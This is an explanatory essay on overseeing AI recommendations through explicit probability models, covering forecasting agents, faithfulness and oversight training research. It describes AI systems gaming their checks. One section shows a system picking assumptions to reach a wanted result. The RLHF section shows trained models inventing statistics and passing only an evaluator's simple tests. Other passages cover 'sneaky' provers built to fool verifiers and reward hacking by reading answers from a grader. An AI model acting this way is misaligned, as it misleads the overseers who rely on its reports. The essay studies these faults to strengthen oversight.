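# Explicit probability models as a way to oversee AI recommendations

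## What an explicit probability model shows an overseer

An explicit probability model is a written calculation of a probability from stated assumptions and evidence, which anyone can rerun with different inputs. One proposal for overseeing AI advisers is to require such a model with every recommendation, one that states the starting probability, the evidence, the weight of each item and the arithmetic that combines them. This may help overseers find errors and deception. But it may do little more than make the recommendation more convincing, since a page of figures tends to look more rigorous than an opinion. Few researchers have tested the requirement directly, so most of the relevant evidence comes from related fields such as forecasting, intelligence analysis and drug appraisal.

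### The overseer's problem

An overseer is the person or body that must accept, reject or correct an AI system's recommendation. One example is a safety manager at a manufacturer whose AI system advises recalling a product. The company uses the system because it can work through more test data than the staff can, which is also why the manager may be unable to tell when its advice is wrong. Methods that help weaker overseers supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do are called scalable oversight. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge.

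*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with the example of people with no clinical training who must get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature themselves. They might accept only answers that the model repeats consistently and supports with reasonable-sounding evidence, but those answers could still be wrong. In a small experiment by the same researchers, people who answered hard multiple-choice questions by chatting with an unreliable AI assistant scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant alone. This suggests that non-experts can sometimes correct a more knowledgeable system. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory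 using scalable oversight protocols in production.

The safety manager could repeat the whole analysis, which would defeat the purpose of having the system, or take the advice on trust. By asking for the probability model, the manager can instead try to check just the parts of the argument that matter most.

### One recommendation in three forms

Suppose company policy is to recall a product if its chance of failure exceeds 60%, and the AI system advises a recall.

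The AI could support its advice with only a confidence figure, such as 75%. The manager can compare that figure with the threshold and, over many recommendations, check whether products given a 75% chance of failure fail about three times in four. But the manager has no reasoning to examine for this product.

A prose rationale gives the manager more to check. The system might write that such failures are uncommon, but that three reports point to a weak seal and together make failure about 75% likely. The manager can then look up the reports, but can't work out how much each one counted or what the figure would be without one of them. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) write that AI forecasting agents commonly collect evidence, weigh it in prose and then attach a probability with no calculation connecting the two.

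An explicit model supplies that calculation. It starts from a base probability, which is the probability before counting the case-specific evidence. Here it is 10%, because one in ten comparable products has failed. Each report then has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. If 60% of failing products and 20% of sound products attract a report like this one, the ratio is 3.

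Bayes' rule joins the pieces. For a claim F (the product will fail) and evidence E, it states that P(F given E) = P(E given F) × P(F) ÷ P(E). The same formula holds for "not F", and dividing one by the other cancels P(E). What remains is the odds form, in which "odds" means the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio of the evidence

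We can multiply the likelihood ratios for several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are conditionally independent. Here, this means that if we already knew whether the product would fail, learning the content of one report would not change what we expect the others to contain. To convert odds to a probability, we divide the odds by one plus the odds.

A base probability of 10% is odds of 1/9. Three reports with a ratio of 3 each multiply the odds by 27, which gives 3, and odds of 3 are a probability of 75%. The advice to recall follows. But the manager can now change the inputs:

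| Version of the model | Starting odds | Combined ratio | Final odds | Probability | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 1/9 | 27 | 3 | 75% | Recall |
| Two reports rest on the same test | 1/9 | 9 | 1 | 50% | No recall |
| Base probability is 5% | 1/19 | 27 | 1.42 | 59% | No recall |

The manager can also find the break-even points. With all three reports counted, the recall advice holds for any base probability above about 5.3%. With the base probability left at 10%, it holds as long as the three ratios multiply to more than 13.5. The manager can therefore see that any extra time is best spent checking past failure rates and where the reports came from.

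### Five faults, and where they can be seen

Arithmetic errors are the easiest faults to catch. If the system had converted odds of 3 into 80% instead of 75%, a simple program or anyone with a calculator could find the mistake without knowing anything about the product.

The manager can't detect false inputs by checking the calculation alone. It would still be internally consistent if the real failure rate of comparable products were 5%, if a likelihood ratio had no data behind it, or if a report did not exist. The written model identifies the numbers to look up, but the manager needs failure records and the reports themselves to test them.

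A careful reader can spot evidence counted twice if two reports cite the same test by name, but if they paraphrase the test without citing it, somebody has to trace where each report got its facts. Two reports can also overlap only partly. Suppose the second adds a little to the first, so that its likelihood ratio is 1.5 once the first is known. The final odds are then 1.5 and the probability is exactly 60%, which does not exceed the threshold.

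An omitted factor is even harder to spot. Suppose inspectors examined the product in the field and found nothing wrong, a result three times as probable for a sound product as for a failing one. Its likelihood ratio is 1/3, and including it would lower the probability that the product is failing to 50%. But nothing in the calculation shows that the inspection is missing, so only someone who knows about it, or knows that such inspections usually take place, can raise it.

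The last fault is choosing assumptions to reach a wanted result. Suppose the records could support any base probability from 4% to 12%, depending on which past products count as comparable. A system that favours a recall could try several comparison groups and submit the one that gives 10%. Every number would be defensible and every step correct. If the manager reran the model across the whole range, they would find that the advice changes if the base probability is below 5.3%. That is a reason for suspicion, but the manager would need a record of the versions the system discarded to tell whether it chose in good faith. Alternatively, somebody else could fix the comparison group before anyone sees the result. This fault is probably the most important one for deception, and the displayed calculation alone gives little protection against it.

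### Faithfulness and checkability

A displayed calculation may not be the one that produced the advice. A language model can recommend a recall for other reasons and then write out a calculation that ends above 60%. Faithfulness, the degree to which displayed reasoning is the reasoning that produced the answer, is separate from plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that led to the output.

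Nobody can settle the matter by observing those computations directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict how the model will answer closely related questions. In the recall example, the manager could tell the system that two of the reports rest on the same test. The displayed model would then imply a probability of 50% and no recall. If the system still advises a recall and produces new ratios to justify it, the original calculation probably did not drive the advice. However, a system may pass one test of faithfulness and fail another.

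Checkability is how easily an overseer can test whether a claim is true, whatever process produced it. A model can be checkable without being faithful. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) compares this to a person who reaches an answer by intuition and works out a justification afterwards. The justification doesn't describe how the person found the answer, but it still helps others decide if they can verify it. Likewise, if the manager can confirm the 10% and the three ratios from company records, the 75% is still justified, however the system arrived at it.

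Conversely, a system might have used the ratios it displays but drawn them from thousands of learned numerical weights that no manager could assess. Faithfulness also doesn't make a claim true. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation correctly reports what a model relies on, but doesn't establish whether the model is right about the world.

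Which property matters more depends on what the overseer has to decide. Fok and Weld argue that checkability matters more for a single decision. They tabulated 29 results from earlier studies of people making decisions with AI advice. In only five did explanations clearly help the human and the AI together outperform either alone, and in all five the explanation let people verify the answer. However, the tasks differed in many other respects, and Fok and Weld themselves classified which explanations allowed verification. They also note that some checks work in only one direction. A valid path drawn through a maze proves that a route exists, but a faulty path does not prove that there is none. Similarly, a manager who finds a mistake in the recall calculation has not shown that the product is safe.

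Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, reach a similar position through an analogy with courts. An appeal judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and does not try to discover what actually moved the trial judge. But they make an exception when there is evidence of a bribe, and an overseer who fears deception is in the position of an appeal judge who suspects one. Checking the stated reasons may be enough to decide on this recall, but faithfulness also matters a great deal when deciding whether to keep using the system.

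### Two expectations

The case for requiring explicit models is that they expose faults. In the lecture *Why Model?*, Epstein (2008), who builds social simulations, argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already running a model, usually an implicit one with hidden assumptions that nobody has tested for consistency. Writing the model down lets other people replicate the result, change the assumptions and try a wide range of values to see which uncertainties matter. Applied to AI advice, the argument in its strongest form is that an overseer who could never have produced the analysis can still find the assumptions its conclusion depends on most. A deceptive system also has to commit to particular numbers, any of which an outsider may be able to contradict.

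The opposing expectation is that explicit models give recommendations unearned authority. The classic example is a 1964 robbery trial in Los Angeles. Witnesses described a white woman with a blond ponytail leaving in a partly yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. The prosecutor had a mathematics instructor explain that the probabilities of independent events can be multiplied. The prosecutor then supplied the probabilities himself, including one in ten for a partly yellow car and one in four for a man with a moustache. He arrived at one chance in 12 million that a random couple would match, and the jury convicted the defendants.

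The California Supreme Court reversed the man's conviction on appeal. Justice Sullivan wrote in *People v. Collins* (1968) that there was no evidence for any of the figures. Beards and moustaches also overlap, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent makes the combination seem rarer than it is. The calculation also left out the possibility that the witnesses were mistaken or the robbers disguised. Sullivan wrote of such equations that "few juries could resist the temptation to accord disproportionate weight to that index". The prosecutor had invited the jurors to substitute their own estimates, so in principle they could have rerun the model. The opinion rests on the judges' reading of the trial record, and no one measured how much the figure swayed the jurors.

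The same case also supports the first expectation. The prosecutor's model was explicit, so the appeal court could use his own figure to show what was wrong with his argument. If the chance of a match is one in 12 million and about 12 million couples might have been in the area, the expected number of matching couples is one. The chance of no match is then about 37%, of exactly one match about 37%, and of two or more about 26%. The witnesses saw a matching couple, so at least one exists, and the chance that there is another is therefore 26 out of 63, or over 40%. The prosecutor's calculation had left out the number of other couples, which is the sort of information that a base probability supplies. The appeal court had time and mathematical help to find this error, which the jurors lacked. The defence lawyer objected but apparently didn't have the training to explain what was wrong.

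### Counting both kinds of mistake

Overreliance is accepting an AI system's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Lawyers have long disagreed about which is the greater danger with statistical evidence. Thompson and Schumann (1987) describe some legal commentators who expected jurors to exaggerate the value of such evidence and others who expected jurors to underuse it.

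People sometimes reject AI advice they should follow, and sometimes rely on it too much. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with help from an AI system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. Their accuracy was 53.9% with the system's help and 55.5% without it. In Dell'Acqua's study of 181 professional recruiters, those given a system that was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse than those given one that was 75% accurate.

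A test of explicit models can mislead if it counts only how often people accept faulty recommendations and not how often they reject sound ones. Suppose managers review 100 recommendations, of which 20 are faulty. With a prose rationale, they accept 15 of the faulty ones and reject 10 of the 80 sound ones, making 25 mistakes. With an explicit model, they accept only 5 faulty ones but reject 30 sound ones because they have become suspicious of every assumption, making 35 mistakes. An experimenter who looked only at the faulty recommendations would report a large success. Whether the explicit model is an improvement depends on how much harm a needless recall does compared with a missed failure.

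The test also needs a sensible definition of wrong advice. If the 75% estimate is correct, one in four recalled products would never have failed, yet the manager made no mistake in recalling them. For this reason, Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by outcomes and prefer to ask whether the person deferred to whichever party was more likely to be right. Experimenters can avoid some of this difficulty by planting known faults in some models and leaving the others sound.

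Existing studies don't clearly predict whether an explicit probability model would help an overseer judge AI recommendations. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed good AI advice and rejected bad advice. Aids such as explanations helped people do this in seven studies, made them worse at it in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, who may handle a probability model quite differently from a safety manager or a regulator.

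## Forecasting agents that must show their calculation

Researchers who build AI forecasters have gone furthest in making AI systems show how they reach a probability. Forecasts are also easy to test, because researchers can soon compare them with what happened. The forecasters are usually agents, meaning language models that can search the web and run code. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues introduced AuditForecast, a set of instructions and an output form that make such an agent derive its probability in fixed steps.

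### From a question to a probability

The agent first runs a quick search to establish the current situation, then decides whether a quantitative model suits the question. If one does, the agent records the model, its inputs and its assumptions. It searches for the input values only after this step, so that stray commentary has less influence on the estimate, and then runs code to compute the base probability. If no quantitative model fits, the instructions allow a qualitative judgement as the base probability.

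Next, the agent lists factors, which are current developments or special circumstances that the base probability leaves out. It checks that the base probability doesn't already reflect any of them (the scope check) and that no two factors have the same cause (the independence check). Both checks guard against double counting, and the agent merges, revises or drops factors that fail.

Finally, the agent gives each factor an odds multiplier, which is its estimate of the likelihood ratio, and multiplies the base odds by all the multipliers. The output form has separate fields for the evidence, the reason the base probability doesn't already account for the factor, and the multiplier.

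One of the published forecasts concerns whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The agent assumed that the price had no tendency to rise or fall and that its percentage changes follow a bell curve. The overnight price was $296.71, so the shares needed to rise by 1.1%. The agent put the standard deviation of a day's change at 1.53%, the average of one figure from recent prices and another from option prices. The required rise was therefore 0.72 standard deviations, and a bell curve puts 23.6% of outcomes above that point. Three factors then changed the estimate:

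| Step | Multiplier | Probability after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Base probability | – | 23.6% |
| Weak overnight prices for stock index futures | 0.85 | 20.7% |
| Repeated failure to stay above $300 | 0.78 | 17.0% |
| Strong earnings and a share buyback | 1.12 | 18.6% |

The shares closed below $300. Three AI research agents that answered the same question in prose gave probabilities of 75%, 45% and 43%. The one that gave 45% wrote that if daily changes have a standard deviation of about 1%, a rise of 0.7% or more has a 30–40% chance. If the changes follow a bell curve, the chance is 24%. A reader can catch that error, but the agent then weighed other considerations in prose, so nobody can work out how much the error affected the final figure.

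A reader can rerun the AuditForecast calculation with different inputs. Using only one of the two volatility figures gives a base probability between 22.6% and 24.4%, so the choice of figure hardly matters. The starting price matters more, since using the previous day's close of $297.84 gives a base probability of about 32% and a final forecast of 26%.

The agent had good reason to use the overnight price, which was more recent. But that makes it doubtful that the first factor, the weak index futures, should count as separate evidence. Apple's shares had already slipped 0.4% since the close, much like the futures, which were down between 0.2% and 0.5%. The agent justified the factor by noting that its model assumes no upward or downward tendency, which is true but doesn't address the overlap. Without the factor, the forecast is 21%. An overseer with some knowledge of markets could find this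 fault from the written forecast alone.

Two other published forecasts are harder to check. In one, the agent started from a base probability of 47% and applied two multipliers to the odds, giving the Seattle Mariners a 56% chance of beating the St. Louis Cardinals at baseball. But putting the teams' records into the displayed formula gives a base probability of 34%. The agent mentioned that it had shifted both records towards 50% because it was early in the season, but not by how much. To reach 47%, it would have had to move each record about four-fifths of the way to 50%. Without the shift, the multipliers give Seattle a 43% chance, which makes St. Louis the favourite. Seattle won, and the shift may have been sensible, but it changed the odds more than either of the displayed multipliers.

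The other forecast gave a singer a 72% base probability of exceeding 206 million streams in a week. The agent estimated 149 million streams on Spotify and a worldwide total 1.45 to 1.55 times as large, or 216 to 231 million. Since that entire range is above the threshold, the 28% chance of falling short must come from an allowance for "moderate variance" that the agent never quantified.

### Accuracy compared with prose

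Cao and colleagues compared AuditForecast with an agent that used the same language model but searched freely and weighed the evidence in prose. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The questions came from two prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, and from a forecasting benchmark called FutureX. With the language model GPT-5.4, the scores were:

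| Source | Questions | Prose forecasts | AuditForecast | Market prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 562 | 0.1342 | 0.1225 | 0.1494 |
| Kalshi | 220 | 0.1028 | 0.0870 | 0.1060 |
| FutureX | 49 | 0.1274 | 0.0922 | – |

AuditForecast did better than prose, lowering the score by about 9% on Polymarket and 15% on Kalshi. It also beat prose on all three sources with two other language models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, though market prices beat both models on Kalshi. On 142 Polymarket questions, it did better than three more elaborate research agents and cost less per question. Requiring an explicit calculation apparently doesn't have to make forecasts worse or more expensive.

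The size of the gain is less certain. The main scores are reported without margins of error, and many of the stock questions depended on the same few days of trading, so the 562 questions provide fewer than 562 independent tests. The benefit also varied by subject. The score for cryptocurrency questions on Polymarket fell from 0.1599 to 0.1257, but the score for sports fell only from 0.2538 to 0.2517, which is still slightly worse than answering 50% every time. All the events were decided within a week of the forecast, so the results provide little evidence about slower or rarer events such as product failures.

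To see which steps mattered, the researchers removed or replaced them one at a time on 37 Polymarket events:

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full AuditForecast | 0.0764 |
| Factors add or subtract percentage points | 0.0807 |
| Agent combines the factors in prose | 0.0815 |
| No scope check | 0.0817 |
| No independence check | 0.0824 |

Every change made the forecasts worse, but the differences are small given how few events there were. Choosing the quantitative model before searching also helped. Agents that searched first made about twice as many searches, and their base probabilities scored worse (0.0882 instead of 0.0802).

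The base probability accounts for most of the accuracy. On 369 Polymarket questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, it scored 0.0980 alone, and adding all the factors improved the score only to 0.0938. An overseer with little time should probably check the base probability first.

The independence check reduced double counting but did not eliminate it. It led the agent to merge factors in 43% of the events examined. In those events, the check cut the average number of factors from 2.62 to 1.12, and the forecasts were less overconfident. Two stronger language models judged the rate of double counting to be 12.7% without the check. With the check, one judged it to be 5.8% and the other 8.7%.

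Cao and colleagues also tried a looser requirement, asking the agent to list its evidence, give each item a weight and combine the weights in any way. On 149 questions, this scored worse than AuditForecast with both language models they tried. The agent almost always started at 50% and then added or subtracted the weights. In one forecast, it subtracted 0.13 from 0.50 to get 0.37. Anyone can rerun this calculation, but nothing supports the 50% and the weights have no defined meaning. An organisation whose rule only asks for "the calculation" could receive something like this.

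### An audit with hindsight

After the events, the researchers looked for recurring faults in the written forecasts. They had a language model with web access reconstruct what had happened between each forecast and its outcome, then judge the agent's factors. It rated 73% of the factors in GPT-5.4's stock forecasts as pointing in the right direction and 66% as having a multiplier of reasonable size. The agent had captured most of the relevant factors it could have found at the time, but missed a noticeable share. When it got the size of a factor wrong, it overstated the effect much more often than it understated it.

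The clearest omission was in stock forecasts for 22 April 2026. News about a ceasefire involving Iran was a dominant cause of the market's rise that day, but the agent included it as a factor in only about half of the forecasts. The agent had often found the news and mentioned it in its summary of the search results. A careful reader could have noticed the omission by comparing that summary with the list of factors, though people tend to overlook what a list leaves out.

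These percentages come from an AI judge with hindsight, which makes them weak evidence about what an overseer would catch. Suppose a factor deserves a multiplier of 1.5, which raises a probability of 50% to 60%. The event still won't happen four times in ten, and in those cases a judge who knows the outcome may wrongly conclude that the factor pointed the wrong way. A single outcome also can't show whether the multiplier should have been 1.5 or 2. The instructions did let the judge call a multiplier hard to judge. The judge could also look up what had moved the market, whereas an overseer has to decide before anyone knows.

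Cao and colleagues included no human overseers in these experiments, so they did not measure whether people who read the structured forecasts find more errors than people who read prose, or simply trust the forecasts more. They warn against treating a structured forecast as a guarantee of reliability.

### Reading each piece of evidence alone

An AuditForecast agent sees all the evidence while it sets the multipliers, so it could settle on an answer first and then pick multipliers that produce it. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes this harder by never showing the language model all the evidence at once.

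LEAP starts after another agent has collected the evidence. It first sets a starting distribution, which serves as the base probability. Where reliable past data exist, such as a price history, a program computes the distribution from them. Otherwise, the language model supplies it without using any evidence, or LEAP uses a neutral starting point. The language model then receives each item of evidence separately, along with the question but without the other evidence or a running total.

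For questions with a list of possible answers, the language model reports in words whether the item supports or opposes each answer. A fixed table turns the words into numbers. If several answers can be true at once, "strong support" for an answer means the item has a probability of 0.85 if the answer is true and 0.15 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of about 5.7. The language model also names the original source behind each item, and LEAP keeps only one item per source, so that five articles about the same announcement don't count five times. LEAP can also have the model read an item several times and give less weight to items on which the readings disagree.

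A program then combines everything with a closed-form update, a formula that gives the forecast without further judgement by the language model. It also recomputes the forecast with each item left out in turn, which shows how much each one changed the result. In one question about identifying a cathedral from clues, a language model that read all the evidence together gave the wrong building a probability of 85%, while LEAP gave the right one 54%. Two items had each shifted the forecast by about 25 percentage points, in opposite directions, so a reader would know which two to examine.

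Chen and colleagues tested LEAP on 347 tasks with five language models, giving LEAP and the ordinary method the same evidence. Only 157 tasks came from a forecasting benchmark, and the rest were adapted from factual questions. Accuracy rose with all five models, but the Brier score improved with only three and was marginally worse with the other two. On a subset of 60 tasks, the score was 0.2689 for the ordinary method and 0.2057 for LEAP. These figures aren't comparable with AuditForecast's because they are averaged over answer options. LEAP's score worsened to 0.2299 when it kept every item from the same source, and to 0.2808, worse than the ordinary method, without the starting distribution. Giving the ordinary method the same starting distribution improved its score only to 0.2510, so the separate readings seem to help as well.

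A forecast of Apple's highest share price on 23 January 2026 shows what an overseer can see in LEAP. The starting distribution came from the latest seven daily highs and had a centre of $250.74 and a standard deviation of $7.52. The language model misread an analyst's target price of $190 as an estimate of that day's high. The program automatically rejected this figure because it was more than four standard deviations from the centre. The final forecast was $250.16, with a standard deviation of $5.70. The actual high was $249.41, slightly closer to the ordinary method's forecast of $249.00.

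The published figures also suggest that LEAP missed a double count. One of the two most influential pieces of evidence was the previous day's high of $250.74, which is exactly the centre of the starting distribution. LEAP compares the sources of evidence items with one another, but apparently not with the data behind the starting distribution. Without that evidence item, the standard deviation would be about $6.40, so the forecast is more confident than it should be. The leave-one-out figure records only the 15-cent change in the centre, so an overseer who relied on it would consider the item nearly harmless.

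### What mechanical combination guarantees

When a program combines the numbers, the answer comes from the numbers displayed. This removes one worry about faithfulness, that the calculation was added after the fact. LEAP gives stronger assurance than AuditForecast because separate code performs the final step. In AuditForecast, the agent is told to use code but enters the final probability itself, so the overseer should repeat the multiplication, which takes seconds.

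Combining multipliers mechanically doesn't explain why one of them is 1.5 and not 3. In the baseball forecast, the agent gave Seattle's better starting pitcher a multiplier of 1.6 because starting pitchers have a large effect on single games. That reason justifies a multiplier above 1, but it would justify 1.2 or 3 equally well. Seattle's chance of winning is 49% with 1.2 and 71% with 3. The overseer can see where the judgement enters the calculation but has nothing to check it against, because the agent cited no past games with a similar difference between pitchers.

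The multipliers are fairly repeatable. When Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five times on each of 50 events, the final probabilities had an average standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. The agent often described the same factor in different words, and in 86% of those cases its multipliers pointed in the same direction. But a language model that always exaggerates a certain kind of news would also be consistent.

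LEAP's fixed table shows where its numbers come from but doesn't show that they are right. Chen and colleagues tested the numbers by halving and doubling the strength of all the evidence on the logarithmic scale, which turns a ratio of 5.7 into about 2.4 or 32. The Brier scores on the 60 tasks were 0.2166 at half strength, 0.2057 at normal strength and 0.2139 at double strength, and all three beat the ordinary method. But for a claim that starts at 50%, one strongly supporting item would raise the probability to 70% at half strength, 85% at normal strength and 97% at double strength. An overseer therefore can't tell from a good average score which of these probabilities to believe, and in the recall example a threshold could easily fall between them.

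Having the language model read each item of evidence separately makes it harder for the model to choose numbers that add up to a desired total. It doesn't prevent bias, since the model is still given the question and could favor the same answer in every reading. Another drawback is that some evidence only makes sense beside other evidence. For example, the importance of a correction depends on the report it corrects.

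A model can also have the relevant probabilities and still recommend the wrong action. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.5 the probabilities and how bad each kind of mistake would be, and asked only for the best action. It reliably chose the action this information implied when using moderate reasoning effort, but did so in only 87% to 90% of cases with reasoning switched off. An organisation can prevent these errors by setting the decision threshold itself and having a program apply it.

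### Models whose structure an AI writes

AuditForecast and LEAP both fix the form of the calculation in advance. In *ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a language model also determines what goes into the calculation. The model writes sentences for and against an outcome, extracts factors from them and groups related ones. It then proposes hidden common causes that link the factors, and supplies the probabilities. A program averages the results of two calculations, one that treats the factors as independent and one that allows for the common causes.

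The researchers tested how well ANCHOR agreed with human judgements about which of two situations better supports an outcome. It scored 0.606, compared with 0.526 for an earlier method using the same language model and 0.333 for random guessing. However, the calculation starts from even odds, so it has no real base probability. Qiu and colleagues warn that the language model may invent parts of the structure, which then enter the calculation. ANCHOR gives an answer in nearly every case, and they acknowledge that it may therefore match a situation to the factors confidently but wrongly when "unknown" would be the right answer. An overseer also has to check the proposed causes, and rerunning the calculation with different numbers won't show that a cause doesn't exist.

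Squiggle AI gives a language model even more freedom. A user asks for an estimate, such as the cost-effectiveness of a charity, and the tool writes a program, typically 100 to 200 lines long, that the user can edit and rerun. Its developers warn that the estimates are often highly overconfident and leave out important considerations, and that separate runs on the same question often reach very different results. Their experience is with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind current models. They advise users to generate several versions and compare them, which is sensible as long as the overseer sees every version and not only the most convenient one.

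The most ambitious version of the idea is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would answer a question by averaging the predictions of competing theories about the world, weighted by how probable the data make each theory. Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network would approximate the average, and an overseer could not redo that step by hand. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a component that proposes intermediate statements, like the steps in a proof sketch. The system can show these statements with its answer, but it can also answer without them. The researchers prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. The proof doesn't cover honest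 mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also give requirements, but no algorithm, for turning raw text into data that separates what somebody claimed from what is true. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to the work, according to LawZero (2026), the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. The first will be a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI system's action will cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

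## Training that rewards convincing or checkable reasoning

AuditForecast and LEAP get their calculations by prompting an already trained language model. If organisations begin to require explicit probability models, developers will probably also train AI systems to write them. They can reward right answers, reasoning that a checker finds convincing, or both. The choice affects how easily people can find mistakes afterwards.

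### Wrong answers that win approval

Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a sample of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This training rewards a wrong answer that looks right to the raters as much as a correct one.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training makes wrong answers more convincing when nobody intends it to. In a reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two rewards, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and one based on the general preferences of chatbot users. In a programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two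 simplest available tests, because people who check programs tend to write a few simple tests.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after the training. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

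| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Mistaken judgements overall, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate, but the evaluators approved their answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, because the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

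Some of the techniques would work just as well in a probability model. In one argument, the trained model invented statistics to support a wrong answer, and the evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The evaluator could check the passage, but most people would have needed much longer than three minutes to read it. In the programming task, one of the trained model's programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, so evaluators had to rely on their tests instead of following the logic. A manager who checks every recall calculation in the same few places uses a similarly small and predictable set of tests.

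Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness alone. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem. But the explanations in the reading task were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure.

The models in these experiments were small even for 2024, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. An overseer with a week and access to company records might do much better, though a current AI system could also produce far subtler errors. A detector that reads a model's internal activity did little better than guessing on the models in these experiments, although it had almost perfectly identified models deliberately trained to write flawed code.

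### Provers and a weaker verifier

Rewarding only correct answers can also make reasoning harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its answers were still right, but its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

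To address this, the researchers set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier scores how likely a solution is to be correct. For each problem, the prover receives one of two roles. A "helpful" prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, while a "sneaky" prover earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

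In each round of training, the verifier first learns to separate correct from incorrect solutions, using examples from earlier provers. The prover is then trained against it. When a solution scores above the average for its problem, the prover is rewarded by the excess if the solution suits its assigned role and penalised by the same amount if it doesn't. Any other solution brings a fixed penalty. In the next round, a new verifier is also trained on the latest deceptive solutions.

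The aim is completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that such a game has a suitable equilibrium exactly when both properties hold, but the proof assumes provers that can represent any strategy, which real language models can't. In practice, the researchers looked for verifiers that became harder to fool.

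Over successive rounds of training, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. The sneaky prover's errors became subtler, and people apparently caught fewer of them, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than that range, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust.

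The helpful prover remained less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggested avoiding it by letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to turn its work into a checkable proof. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) applies this idea, using a translator to rewrite the solutions of an already trained model. The rewritten solutions seemed easier to check and were no less accurate, but people have not yet evaluated them.

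A developer could adapt the method to recall recommendations. The sneaky prover would write probability models that count the same test twice or leave out an inspection, and the verifier would learn to reject them. However, the method needs known answers. A developer who plants a double count knows it is there, but often nobody knows the right base probability or likelihood ratio. Actual outcomes are a poor substitute, because a verifier trained on them would learn to mark a correct estimate of 75% as wrong whenever the product turned out sound.

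### When the penalty reaches the reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can reveal misconduct that isn't visible in the answer. One example is reward hacking, which means earning the reward through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as reading the answer from the grading program. According to *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, a language model that read another model's reasoning was much better at catching reward hacking in programming tasks than a monitor that saw only the other model's actions and outputs.

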